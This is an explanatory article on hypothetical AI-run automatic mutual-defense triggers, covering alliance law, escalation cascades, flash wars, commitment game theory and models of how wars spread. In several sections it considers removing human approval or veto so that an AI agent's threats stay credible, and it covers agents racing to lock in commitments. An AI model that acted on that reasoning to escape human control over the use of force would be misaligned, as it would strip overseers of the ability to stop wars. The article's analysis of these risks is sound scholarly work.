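# Automatic Mutual-Defense Triggers Run by AI Agents and the Speed of Escalation

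## What an automatic mutual-defense trigger is

In a mutual-defense treaty, states promise to help any member that is attacked. After an attack, though, each government still decides for itself whether the promise applies and how to keep it. A mutual-defense trigger would settle those questions in advance with a rule under which an attack on one ally sets off a response by another. The trigger is automatic when a machine carries it out without a new human decision. The machine might be an AI agent, a program that reads incoming information and takes a series of actions without a person directing each one.

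No alliance has announced such an arrangement. It could deter attacks, because an enemy certain that allies will help has less reason to attack. But a mistake or a small border incident could also pull in one country after another before anyone has had time to talk. Which effect would be stronger depends on details that ordinary treaties deliberately leave vague.

### How a defense treaty works today

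Lawyers use the term *casus foederis*, Latin for "case of the treaty", for the event that obliges an ally to act. For NATO, the alliance of 32 North American and European states, that event is an armed attack on a member. Under Article 5 of the *North Atlantic Treaty*, the allies treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and each must assist by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Article 6 limits this duty to attacks within a defined area, and Article 11 lets each ally act through its own constitutional processes, which in some countries include a vote in parliament.

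The words "as it deems necessary" let each ally decide how to help, and the help need not involve force. According to NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5*, the duty arises when a member has suffered an armed attack, which the allies judge case by case, and that member asks for help or consents to it. The treaty prescribes no procedure for any of this. The vague wording was a compromise. In the 1940s the European negotiators wanted American forces to deploy automatically if an attack came, and the United States refused to promise that. An automatic trigger would revive the European request, with allies relying on software instead of trusting each other to respond.

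NATO has acted under Article 5 once, after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. On the evening of 12 September the allies agreed that the article would apply if the attack had been directed from abroad. On 2 October, after a briefing on the investigations, they concluded that it had been. Two days later they approved eight measures, such as sharing intelligence and opening ports and airfields, and on 9 October radar aircraft began patrolling American skies. The allies had agreed conditionally within a day, but attributing the attack took them almost three more weeks.

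In a more recent case, governments held back even from consultation. On 20 November 2026, Russian missiles landed in southeastern Poland. PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026) counted two missiles and a suspected drone that day. Two days later, Poland had blamed Russia and called an emergency meeting but had not invoked Article 4, under which allies only consult, according to Kommersant's *Польша не задействовала статью 4 Устава НАТО после прилета ракет и дрона* (2026). By 1 December, the count was three cruise missiles, according to ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026), and the allies were still working out a response. They had sent a surveillance plane, and NATO's top commander was considering what else to deploy.

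Eleven days of hesitation provide a mediation window, the time between an incident and the next entry in which diplomacy can still work, though they can also look like weakness. Entry is when a further party joins a conflict by using force. Localization means that the conflict stays with the parties that began it because nobody else enters. Slow allies help localization, but they make their partners fear abandonment, in which an ally promises help and then doesn't give it. Quick and obedient allies worry about entrapment, in which a partner's quarrel drags them into a war against their own interest.

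### The parts of a trigger

To automate the promise of mutual defense, allies would have to break it into six parts that a machine can carry out: sensing, attribution, rule, authority, action and recall.

Sensing means detecting that an attack has happened or is on its way. Radars and satellites already do most of this, and they are sometimes wrong. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction rather than an attack. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, explained Petrov's reasons on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Petrov did not trust the new satellite system, ground radars had detected nothing, and an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him.

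Attribution, or establishing who did it, is harder. A drone that takes off from a country's territory may belong to its army, to a militia or to a third state that wants a war between two others. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that powerful AI will make confident attribution impossible. That seems too strong for physical attacks, which leave wreckage. Polish prosecutors traced the November missiles to a factory in Dubna, Russia, but this did not establish intent, and the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, would say only that the strike was probably deliberate. The worry is more serious for cyberattacks. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside warn in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that AI could help attackers hide, so that the victim retaliates against an uninvolved country.

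The rule connects the finding to a response. A treaty can say "armed attack", but a program needs conditions it can check, such as an explosive drone, a launch point inside a named country and 95 percent confidence in the attribution. Someone has to set these conditions in peacetime, whereas NATO now judges each case as it arises. Scharre points out that a commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not to start a war, and they will understand. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that current language models handle context too, and that developers could train them to be cautious. She has a point. An agent with room for judgment might have caught Petrov's false alarm, but it would also be less predictable, and predictability is the reason for having the trigger.

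Authority is the legal power to order force. A machine can have it only if a government delegates it beforehand, and that delegation is the central political decision. Action, the use of weapons or cyber tools, is technically the easiest part to imagine. In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) describe today's automated defenses as mostly fixed systems that only block incoming threats. They expect machine learning to allow much broader systems that can draw on a country's entire armed forces and counterattack.

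Recall is the ability to stop an autonomous system. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, measures the danger of such a system by its damage potential, the harm it could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. That harm depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the correction takes. Recall is also limited in an alliance because a government cannot call off the enemy's response, even if it can call back its own drones.

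### Three levels of response

Whether automated defense is safe depends on what the machine does, because some tasks are far more dangerous than others.

At the lowest level, an automatic mutual-defense trigger shoots down an incoming weapon. By 2015, at least 30 countries had defenses that could do this automatically under human supervision, according to *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), a talk by Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. These systems protect bases, vehicles and cities against rockets and missiles that arrive too fast for a human operator to respond. They make mistakes, as when American Patriot batteries hit friendly forces in 2003. Automation also hasn't taken over the whole job. In November 2026, fighter jets tried twice to shoot down a drone over Lithuania and missed, according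 to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026).

Limited retaliation goes further, with the machine striking back at the launch site or at the computers behind a cyberattack. In 2014 a leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a program to detect and block cyberattacks without human help. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the suggestion that a later version might also strike back by itself. As far as Deeks and her co-authors could tell in 2018, most cyber defenses still only protected themselves.

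The highest level is joining a war with an open-ended commitment of a country's forces. The nearest precedent is the Soviet "dead hand", a Cold War system for nuclear retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats it as a precedent for automating launch decisions and suggests that such automation might tempt weaker states that are losing ground. But the dead hand was meant to avenge an attack on the Soviet Union itself, not to fulfill a promise to an ally.

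The boundaries between the levels blur easily. After the November missiles, the Polish foreign minister, Radek Sikorski, argued that shooting down a missile over Ukraine, at Ukraine's request, would count as self-defense. NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, said the allies had "no consensus" on the idea. Few would question an interception just inside the Polish border, but the same interception a few kilometers further east, over Ukraine, becomes a political decision. Limited retaliation is also a bigger step for an ally than for the victim of an attack, who is already at war, because an ally that fires even one missile at the attacker adds another country to the war.

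### Who can stop the machine

Scharre distinguishes three relationships between a person and an automated system. With a human "in the loop", the machine does its part and then waits for approval. With a human "on the loop", it continues unless the supervisor stops it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene in time. He treats this relationship as separate from the machine's intelligence. A land mine, for example, is about as simple as a toaster but performs a different task.

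For alliances, the important change is from requiring ministers' approval to giving them only a veto. If ministers must approve each response, the treaty works much as it does now, with faster paperwork, and the trigger is not automatic in the sense used here. If they can only veto a response, a cabinet that cannot agree or cannot be reached enters a war it would otherwise have stayed out of. Ministers also need enough time to use the veto, and a four-minute window at three in the morning is close to no veto. Scharre notes that a supervisor needs time to receive the information, understand that something has gone wrong and work out a remedy.

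In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) distinguish automated self-defense, in which a state in effect lets a machine start an armed conflict, from decision-support systems, which supply predictions or recommendations while people remain the final judges. An AI system that only recommends helping an ally is therefore not an automatic trigger. But Erskine and Miller also stress automation bias, people's habit of accepting what a computer produces. A minister who always accepts the recommendation has delegated the decision in practice, though not formally.

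### One drone, two outcomes

Suppose A, B and C are allies, and their rival, X, has an ally, Y. At two in the morning, a drone from X's territory hits a fuel depot in A and kills two people.

If governments make the decisions, A's ministers meet at dawn and ask B and C to consult. Investigators collect the wreckage, and X claims that the drone strayed off course. B's cabinet believes it was an attack and sends an air-defense battery. C's cabinet has doubts and would need a parliamentary vote to do more than issue a statement, so it issues one. Y watches without intervening. After a week of phone calls, X may have paid compensation or sent another drone, but B, C and Y have not fired a shot. Both A and X have also learned that C hesitates.

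Now give each alliance agents that execute fixed rules. The times and thresholds below are invented, to show the order of events.

1. At 02:01 A's agent traces the flight path to a launch site in X. Its confidence is 96 percent and the threshold is 95, so it sends an alert to the agents of B and C.
2. At 02:02 those agents check the alert against the shared rule. All the conditions hold, and both governments delegated the authority months ago.
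3. At 02:08 B's missiles hit the launch site, and C disables X's drone control network. B and C have entered.
4. At 02:09 Y's agent registers foreign missiles on X's soil. Its rule mirrors the other side's, and at 02:17 Y strikes B's missile launchers.
5. B is now an ally under attack, which meets the condition for A and C to respond to Y.

This is an escalation cascade, a chain in which one party's entry or response sets off the next. The mediation window before the first entry lasted eight minutes. Every agent applied its rule correctly, and the outcome would have been the same if the drone really had strayed. In that case, the response by B and C would have been a false trigger, an automatic response to an attack that did not happen or that the system blamed on the wrong party. By 02:17 that error would no longer have affected how the agents' rules applied, because the strikes on X and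 B would have been real and correctly attributed.

If Y relies on a cabinet instead of an agent, the chain pauses at 02:08 until Y's ministers have met. The argument for automatic triggers is that if X had known the rule and believed it would be carried out, X might have kept its drones far from the border, and the chain would not have started.

### The idea of a flash war

Scharre's 2015 talk to the UN diplomats contains an early use of the term "flash war", meaning a conflict that interacting automated systems escalate faster than people can intervene. He compared it to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market collapsed and recovered very quickly, largely because of interacting trading programs, and warned that autonomous weapons might surprise their owners in the same way. He added that countries are unlikely to show each other their algorithms, which makes surprises more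 likely. In the example above, A, B and C could rehearse with their own agents for years and still not know what Y's agent will do. In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he observed that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that pause trading on stock exchanges when prices move too fast.

Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2023 that if several countries adopt automatic retaliation policies, a false alarm could grow into full-scale war before people step in. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe how politics might lead countries to adopt such policies. In their scenario, leaders who want to look tough in negotiations tighten their red lines and write them directly into the software of drone fleets. Leaders who would like to loosen the rules look weak at home, so the rules stay. One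 border violation then sets off a response that crosses a more serious red line, which triggers a further response. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that no AI has to choose war, since escalation can result from the interaction between automated systems, hurried people and poor information.

These are warnings, and Critch and Tsimerman present theirs as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast. None of the warnings explains how a promise to an ally would spread a clash between two states to a third. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, local fights spread until they are global, and a mutual-defense trigger would be one concrete way for that to happen.

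### What governments have delegated so far

As of late 2026, governments let machines shoot down incoming weapons, usually with a person supervising, but no government has publicly let a machine decide to enter an ally's war. Many have promised to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Erskine and Miller list American policy since 2022, a joint position of Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024, and a 2024 declaration supported by 61 states. They find almost no interest anywhere in full automation.

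Conventional war has no comparable set of promises. International talks on military AI have mainly covered weapons used during a war and rarely the decision to start or join one, a gap Erskine and Miller call a regulatory blind spot. They argue that AI will inevitably take a more direct part in such decisions but concede that this prediction is speculative, which better reflects what is now known. Current practical advice reflects the same uncertainty. In Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a collection of policy briefs from an Australian government-funded project, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks urges close allies to test how their AI systems interact in friendly and hostile settings. She also warns that an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's, which would make a false trigger harder to apologize for.

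Nobody has observed two alliances' agents interacting in a crisis, so the evidence has to come from cases that partly resemble an automatic trigger. Human alliances show how governments treat their promises, but cabinets decide much more slowly than machines. Air defenses work at machine speed but don't bring new countries into a war. Trading programs do set each other off, though an exchange can close the market. In simulated crises, researchers can set exactly the rules they want to study, but the players and language models don't face the consequences of a real war.

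## Game theory: what a promise that cannot be withdrawn does to deterrence

The argument for automating a defense promise comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A government that stays free to decide how to respond to an attack on its ally may fail to deter anyone, because its enemies can work out which response it will prefer, and often that is to stay out. Giving up the option of staying out can make the government and its ally safer. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea in the 1950s. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, recounts that game theorists had mostly assumed such commitment problems away until Schelling drew attention to them.

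### Why a government might tie its own hands

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained the idea with the sale of a house. The buyer wants to pay $16,000, but the seller knows he would pay $20,000 if he had to. Announcing that $16,000 is his limit would not convince the seller. But suppose the buyer makes a legally binding bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see that he will refuse to pay more than $16,000, and so accepts that price.

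Once a country has been attacked, fighting back can no longer prevent the attack and may only add to the damage, so an enemy may doubt that the country will do what it threatened. To make the threat believable, the country has to bind itself beforehand. Schelling wrote, "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment." An enemy that is sure of the response doesn't attack, so the country doesn't have to carry out its threat.

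Schelling's question came out of American policy debate in the mid-1950s, which, according to Fontaine, centered on how to demonstrate the country's commitment to the "free world". He suggested in a footnote that a strong state's defense treaty with a weak one might be a device for "surrendering an embarrassing freedom of choice". His other devices included a small force with no means of retreat and an agent whose instructions are hard to change. An AI agent with locked instructions closely fits that last description, though Schelling had human agents in mind.

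The device works only if the enemy can see it and nobody can undo it. In the house example, the seller could find the third person and pay him to cancel the bet. Similarly, if B's ministers can switch off a trigger, B's enemy can pressure them to do so. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives governments a reason to remove the human.

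Commitment also matters between enemies. War damages both sides, so there should usually be a settlement both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders may still miss it. They may have private information about their strength and resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to promise credibly to keep the settlement later. Hammond and colleagues illustrate the second problem with the hypothesis that in 1914 Germany feared Russia's growing power and Russia had no way to bind itself not to use it. An automatic trigger would make B's promise to its ally believable but would not do the same for X's promises, and X might have attacked because it trusted nobody's promises about the future.

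### A small deterrence game

Suppose A and B are allies and X is considering an attack on A. The numbers below are invented and measure how good or bad each outcome is for X and B, with peace at zero.

| What happens | X | B |
|---|---|---|
| X does not attack | 0 | 0 |
| X attacks and B stays out | 3 | −2 |
| X attacks and B fights | −5 | −4 |

Solving such a game starts with the last decision. After an attack, B loses 2 by staying out and 4 by fighting, so it stays out. X can predict this, so it attacks, expecting to gain 3. A spoken promise from B makes no difference because it doesn't change these payoffs.

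With an automatic trigger that X knows about, B no longer makes the last decision. X must now choose between a loss of 5 and peace, so it leaves A alone. B ends up with 0 instead of −2, even though the trigger only removed the option B would have preferred.

In this game, B can deter X without being certain to fight. If X believes that B will fight with probability p, an attack is worth 3(1 − p) − 5p, or 3 − 8p, to X, which is negative when p is above 3/8. An ordinary government that X thinks has a 40 percent chance of keeping its word is therefore already enough to deter X, and automating the response would only add new ways for it to go wrong. Automation helps most when the attacker seriously doubts the ally's promise or has a lot to gain. If success were worth 20 to X instead of 3, p would have to be above 80 percent. How often governments actually fight for their allies has to be estimated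 from the historical record.

### The price of a mistake

Schelling also remarked that no threat is too large for deterrence if the enemy believes it, because a threat that succeeds does not have to be carried out. That reasoning fails if an automatic trigger can carry out the threat by mistake.

Let e be the chance of a false trigger in a given year, and let q be the chance that X would attack that year if the alliance had no trigger. A false trigger puts B in a war, where it loses 4, so B's expected loss from false triggers is 4e. Without a trigger, B's expected loss is 2q. The trigger is worth having only if 4e is less than 2q, that is, if e is less than q/2.

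If the yearly risk of attack is 10 percent, B can accept a false trigger rate of up to 5 percent. If the risk is 1 percent, the limit is 0.5 percent. The trigger may therefore be worth having only in dangerous years, but a government that switches it off in quiet years has to switch it on again during a crisis, which is itself provocative.

The limit applies to the whole year, and a machine that watches a border makes many judgments in that time. Suppose it examines 1,000 ambiguous incidents and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error on each. The chance of at least one such error during the year is then about 9.5 percent, nearly twice what B can accept when q is 10 percent.

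The factor of one half comes from the invented losses. In general, e must be less than q times the ratio of B's loss from staying out to its loss from fighting. If B's loss from fighting were 40 instead of 4, the limit would fall to q/20. This is a strong argument for limiting what an automatic trigger can do. B may lose little by mistakenly shooting down a drone, so even a fairly error-prone system can be worthwhile for that task, but almost no error rate is low enough for a trigger that commits all of B's forces.

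Two further assumptions make the trigger look better than it is. One is that it deters X completely. If X still attacks with probability r, perhaps because its leaders misread the rule, B also loses 4r, and e + r must stay below q/2. The other is that X can avoid punishment by not attacking. A false trigger would punish X anyway, which weakens its reason to hold back. If X expects to lose 5 with probability e even when it holds back, B's response to a real attack must have a probability above (3 + 5e)/8 to deter it. With a 20 percent false trigger rate, that requirement rises from 37.5 percent to 50 percent.

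A and B would also disagree about how sensitive the trigger should be. Suppose A loses 10 if it faces X alone and 5 if B fights beside it, including in a war that starts by mistake. A then wants the trigger whenever 5e is less than 10q, so when q is 10 percent, A accepts a false trigger rate of up to 20 percent, four times B's limit. The country most likely to be attacked would push for a sensitive trigger, and its partners would bear much of the harm from the mistaken wars that result.

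### How a guarantee can embolden the ally

The game has so far treated A as a passive victim, but real allies have their own quarrels, and a guarantee changes how they conduct them. *Overlapping Alliances and the Risk of Interstate Conflict* (Huang, 2025) traces the dilemma between abandonment and entrapment to the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Tying allies more closely reduces the fear of abandonment but makes entrapment more likely. An automatic trigger takes this to the extreme by removing both A's fear that B will desert it and B's ability to refuse a war that A has brought on itself.

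Suppose A can take a hard line in a dispute with X, for example by seizing a disputed reef. If X gives way, A gains 2. If X fights, A loses 10 alone or 5 with B's help. When the chance of war is w, A takes the risk without an ally only if 2(1 − w) is greater than 10w, so w must be below about 17 percent. If B's help is guaranteed, the limit rises to about 29 percent. At a 25 percent risk of war, A would therefore back off without the guarantee but seize the reef with it, and B's expected loss from that decision would be 1. Economists call this moral hazard, which means that people with insurance take more risks because the insurer bears part of the loss.

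B could promise to fight only if A did not provoke the attack. In theory this solves the problem, because A would again be as cautious as an unprotected state, while X would still face B if it attacked without cause. But the condition is hard to write for a machine. Somebody would have to decide in peacetime whether a patrol in disputed waters, an arrest, or a cyberattack that A denies counts as provocation. X would also have a reason to stage a provocation and blame A. Schelling noted that an opponent can undo a commitment by confusing people about what would count as keeping it. A trigger removes the excuses ministers might make, but X can still try to corrupt the evidence the machine relies on.

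Too many conditions can also leave a promise empty. According to Huang, France built a chain of defense treaties in eastern Europe between the world wars, but these "shallow or conditional pledges" had emboldened Germany by 1939.

Another solution, which weakens the case for automation, is for B to leave its response uncertain. If there is a 40 percent chance that B will fight, X still stays away, since 40 percent is above 3/8. But A now expects to lose 8 in a war, so it takes the hard line only if the risk of war is below 20 percent. The uncertain promise deters X just as well as the trigger does and makes A only slightly bolder than it would be alone. This gives the phrase "as it deems necessary" in NATO's treaty a use beyond getting the United States to sign. The weakness is that X may underestimate the probability. If X puts it at 30 percent, it attacks and starts a war that a clear,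 automatic rule would have prevented.

Huang's own statistics show how hard it is to detect emboldened allies in real data. He studied pairs of states from 1960 to 2000 and measured how many independent defenders each could call on, giving more weight to treaties with strong institutions. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure went with a 23 percent higher yearly risk of a militarized dispute, but only if at least one of the backup treaties was strong. Firm guarantees making allies reckless could explain this, but so could countries with dangerous enemies seeking firm guarantees, and Huang attributes 88 percent of the effect to long-standing rivalries. The result is a good reason to doubt that stronger promises always bring peace, but it is weak evidence that the promises caused the disputes.

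### When the enemy has an ally too

Now suppose Y has made an equally rigid promise to fight anyone who attacks X. If B's trigger fires, Y enters, and B's loss rises from 4 to, say, 8. B's limit on false triggers then falls from q/2 to q/4. If Y's system is as likely as B's to start the war by mistake, the limit for each is q/8. With a 10 percent yearly risk of attack, each system would need a false trigger rate below 1.25 percent.

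Whether B's trigger still deters X depends on how much Y's help is worth to X. X still prefers peace if Y's entry reduces its loss from 5 to 1, but if Y's entry turns that loss into a gain of 1, X attacks even though it knows that B will fight. B would then lose only 2 by staying out, but its trigger forces it to fight, so it loses 8 in a war that the trigger was supposed to prevent.

B would never have installed the trigger if it had known about Y's promise, and Y might have held back if it had known about B's, so the order of events matters. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, where an offer binds its author once signed but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. If both sign before the mail comes, they are stuck with incompatible positions. He added that being unable to receive messages can be an advantage, because nobody can deter a person who cannot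 hear the threat. Two alliances that prepare their triggers in secret are in the same position as the letter writers, and they also may not learn of each other's commitments until a crisis.

Such deadlocks can occur even when both sides have a way to back out. The economist Vincent Crawford studied this in 1982, in a model where two bargainers make demands and each can then withdraw its demand by accepting a penalty whose size only it knows. As Dutta (2011) summarizes the result in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, disagreement can occur, and if high penalties are unlikely, every equilibrium involves some risk of it. (An equilibrium is a set of choices that no player can improve on by changing only its own.) When few commitments stick, there is little harm in trying a bold one, so both sides try, and occasionally both commitments stick. An off switch on each trigger would therefore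 not remove the danger, since each government might count on the other to use its switch.

### The race to commit first

If the first side to bind itself gets its way, each side wants to be first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, but if both do it at the same moment, both die. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could fall into a similar race to commit. His argument concerns agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences. They threaten others whenever they expect to benefit and give in to threats whenever they expect resisting to be worse, so whoever commits first can exploit everyone who commits later. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully or learned much about the others.

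In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems separately decide to punish anyone who bullies them. They define a fair bargain slightly differently, so a demand one considers reasonable counts as bullying to the other. When they meet years later, their decisions lock them into all-out war, although neither wanted to attack anybody. Defense triggers could fail in the same way. One alliance's rule might classify shooting down a missile over a neighboring country as self-defense, while the other's classifies it as an attack. Each rule could look purely defensive to the people who wrote it.

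Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might fail to see the danger and make better commitments. They would benefit from learning and thinking more first, but the advantage of going first pushes them to commit too early, when they might not yet be wise enough to see the danger and might make mistakes that nobody has anticipated. He says people rarely ruin themselves with threats today because they find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its code. He is not certain that the problem is a big one.

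The doubt seems justified for alliances. Governments care about how a dispute began, and their voters often prefer a damaging fight to giving in to a bully, so the first to commit cannot count on getting its way. Governments also like to keep control. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that many predictions of AI-driven nuclear escalation overlook how strongly leaders want to avoid limiting their own choices. It expects states to take fewer risks with automation when they are confident that their nuclear forces could survive a first strike. By the same logic, the governments most likely to join a commitment race would be those that fear losing everything in the first hour, and that fear would make them worse at judging how rigid their rules should be.

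### Promises to hold back

The technology that makes a threat rigid could also make a promise of restraint believable, because a program can read another program, whereas people cannot inspect one another's intentions. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) used this fact to solve the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of two parties who fail to cooperate although both would gain from it.

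Suppose two rivals in a crisis can each hold fire or strike. If both hold fire, each gets 3. If both strike, each gets 1. If only one strikes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each rival does better by striking, whether the other holds fire (4 instead of 3) or strikes (1 instead of 0). So both strike and get 1, when they could have had 3 by holding fire.

In Tennenholtz's version, each side submits a program that chooses for it, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. Suppose both sides submit a program that holds fire if the other program is identical to it and strikes otherwise. The texts match, so both hold fire and get 3. If one side submits anything else, the texts differ, the other side's program strikes, and the cheater gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by switching programs, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium even if the two sides meet only once and no court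 enforces the deal.

Tennenholtz extended the result to any number of players. The players' programs can sustain any outcome that their independent choices could produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to hurt it. If one player submits a different program, all the other programs punish it. This resembles a mutual-defense pact that includes the potential aggressor.

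Comparing programs' texts is fragile, because a single extra space makes two programs count as different. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) explore sturdier methods. The second paper studies programs that run the opponent's program to see what it would do, so that two programs with the same behavior get the same treatment. If each program simulates the other, the simulations can go on forever. A simple fix is for each program to hold fire without simulating anything in a small, random share of cases.

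In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) asked more generally what players can achieve with promises that depend on one another's promises. They begin by warning that if two stores each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. Two defense triggers that each order a response one level harsher than the enemy's last move have the same defect. In a real crisis, they would keep escalating until a person or a shortage of weapons stopped them.

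Their solution is to have each commitment device, meaning the program or agent that chooses on a player's behalf, respond to the other side's device rather than to the action it produces. In their example, each spouse in a divorce may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive toward everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is then never the worse choice, and if both spouses do so, they settle peacefully.

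Kalai and colleagues prove that, in any two-player game with finitely many options, a single set of commitment devices can support every outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as it could guarantee by itself. This includes outcomes that involve a lottery. The devices are voluntary, so a player can always play the original game without committing. The method also extends to more players if those who punish a cheater can coordinate.

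The lotteries matter when two sides want something they cannot divide, such as an island both claim. Each side submits a sealed number, 1 or 2, with a contract that gives the island to one side if the numbers match and to the other if they differ. A side that picks its number at random has an even chance of winning whatever the other does, so the two do not need a trusted referee to toss a coin.

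### What conditional promises need

The theorems show that such deals can exist, but not that rivals would choose good ones. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their game has very many equilibria and that players would probably have to talk to each other to settle on one. Myerson uses a simple game to show why this is an obstacle. Two players get 50 each if both are friendly and 20 each if both are aggressive, but a friendly player who meets an aggressive one gets nothing. If each expects the other to be aggressive, aggression is the rational choice, and neither can improve the outcome alone. Allies and rivals with perfectly readable agents would still need diplomats to agree on which program to run.

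The programs must also be readable, but rivals have good reasons to hide military software. If a published trigger requires 95 percent confidence in the attribution, X knows to keep confidence below that level. Modern AI agents are also hard to read because their behavior depends on billions of numbers rather than a short list of rules. A computer can easily check whether two copies are identical, but predicting what either would do in a crisis is much harder. Hammond and colleagues note that this kind of mutual transparency has not yet found practical applications.

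Each side also needs proof that the program it has read is the one that controls the weapons. Tennenholtz assumes a computer that receives and runs every player's program. Hostile alliances have no such computer, and neither would trust one built by the other. Hammond and colleagues mention cryptographic techniques that could prove which model produced an output. Even a perfect proof would cover only the forces connected to that model, and a government could keep a few missiles under separate command.

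Secrecy about strength need not prevent a deal. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result to players with private information, provided that the deal gives nobody a reason to lie. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that disclose a secret only if the other side's device meets a condition. In some cases, this leads to an efficient deal when an unconditional choice to disclose would not. In principle, rivals could use such devices to overcome the secrecy that Fearon blamed for some wars.

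In Tennenholtz's game, the programs only have to compare two texts, which a computer can do without error. In a crisis, they would have to establish whether the other side had kept its promise to hold fire, using the same sensors and attribution as any other trigger. If each side has a 2 percent chance per year of wrongly detecting a violation, there is about a 4 percent chance a year that mutual restraint will collapse although nobody has broken it. The programs could guard against such mistakes by waiting for an explanation before they strike back, but this would weaken the threat because a real attacker would use the delay to keep attacking.

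## A worked model of speed and reliability

Automating a defense promise would make an ally both more likely to respond and quicker to do so. The deterrence game covered only the likelihood. The simple model below treats likelihood and speed separately. Most of its numbers are invented, so it can illustrate which quantities matter but cannot predict how any real war would spread.

### How far a conflict spreads

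If each state that enters a war has k further partners that might follow it, and each partner does so with probability p, then each entrant brings in R = kp others on average. The victim of the attack brings in R allies, those allies bring in R² more, and so on. Counting the victim but not the attacker, the expected number of parties is 1 + R + R² + R³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1.

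Epidemiologists use the same formula for infections that spread too weakly to cause an epidemic. *Quantifying viral pandemic potential from experimental transmission studies*, for example, uses it to calculate the average length of a chain of infections. *A scaling theory of armed conflict avalanches* (2020) applies similar mathematics to war. It models fighting in Africa as a randomly branching tree, although the branches lead to new places rather than new allies.

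*Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (Jackson and Nei, 2014) provides a plausible starting value for k. It reports an average of 2.5 alliances per country between 1816 and 1950. Subtracting the alliance that brought a country into the war leaves about 1.5, so suppose half of the entrants have one further partner and half have two. If p is 0.5, R is 0.75 and the expected number of parties is 4. Raising reliability by ten percentage points, to a p of 0.6, raises R to 0.9 and the expected number of parties to 10, which is two and a half times as many.

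Most of these wars are smaller than the average, because a few very long chains raise it. Even when p is 0.6, in 28 percent of cases nobody joins the victim.

Once p exceeds two thirds, R is above 1 and the formula no longer applies. A chain may still die out early by chance. *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* explains that a disease with R above 1 can likewise fail to cause an epidemic. About four chains in five die out at p = 0.7, and fewer than two in five do at p = 0.8. With a perfectly obedient trigger (p = 1), the chain stops only when no allies are left.

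### The race between mediation and entry

Mediators have to settle a conflict before the next ally enters. Suppose settlements and entries occur at constant average rates m and r. In any short interval, the chances of a settlement and an entry are in the ratio m to r, so the settlement comes first with probability m/(m + r).

If mediation takes ten days on average, m is 0.1 per day. If entries take five days on average, r is 0.2 per day and diplomacy wins one race in three. If agents cut the average entry time to one minute, r is 1,440 per day and diplomacy wins about one race in 14,400. To restore the old odds, mediators would have to reach a settlement in two minutes on average. The one-in-14,400 figure is itself too high, because the model allows for a settlement in the first few seconds, before anyone could have made a call.

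*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models false alarms of nuclear attack as a similar race. Officers need a random time, averaging y, to recognize a false alarm, while leaders have a fixed time w to decide whether to launch. The probability that officers fail to recognize the false alarm before the deadline is e^(−w/y). If they needed ten minutes on average, they would miss a 30-minute deadline in 5 percent of false alarms and a five-minute deadline in 61 percent. Only the ratio of w to y matters, so halving the time officers need helps as much as doubling the time leaders have. This is a good argument for using AI to check alarms, even if it never decides how to respond to them.

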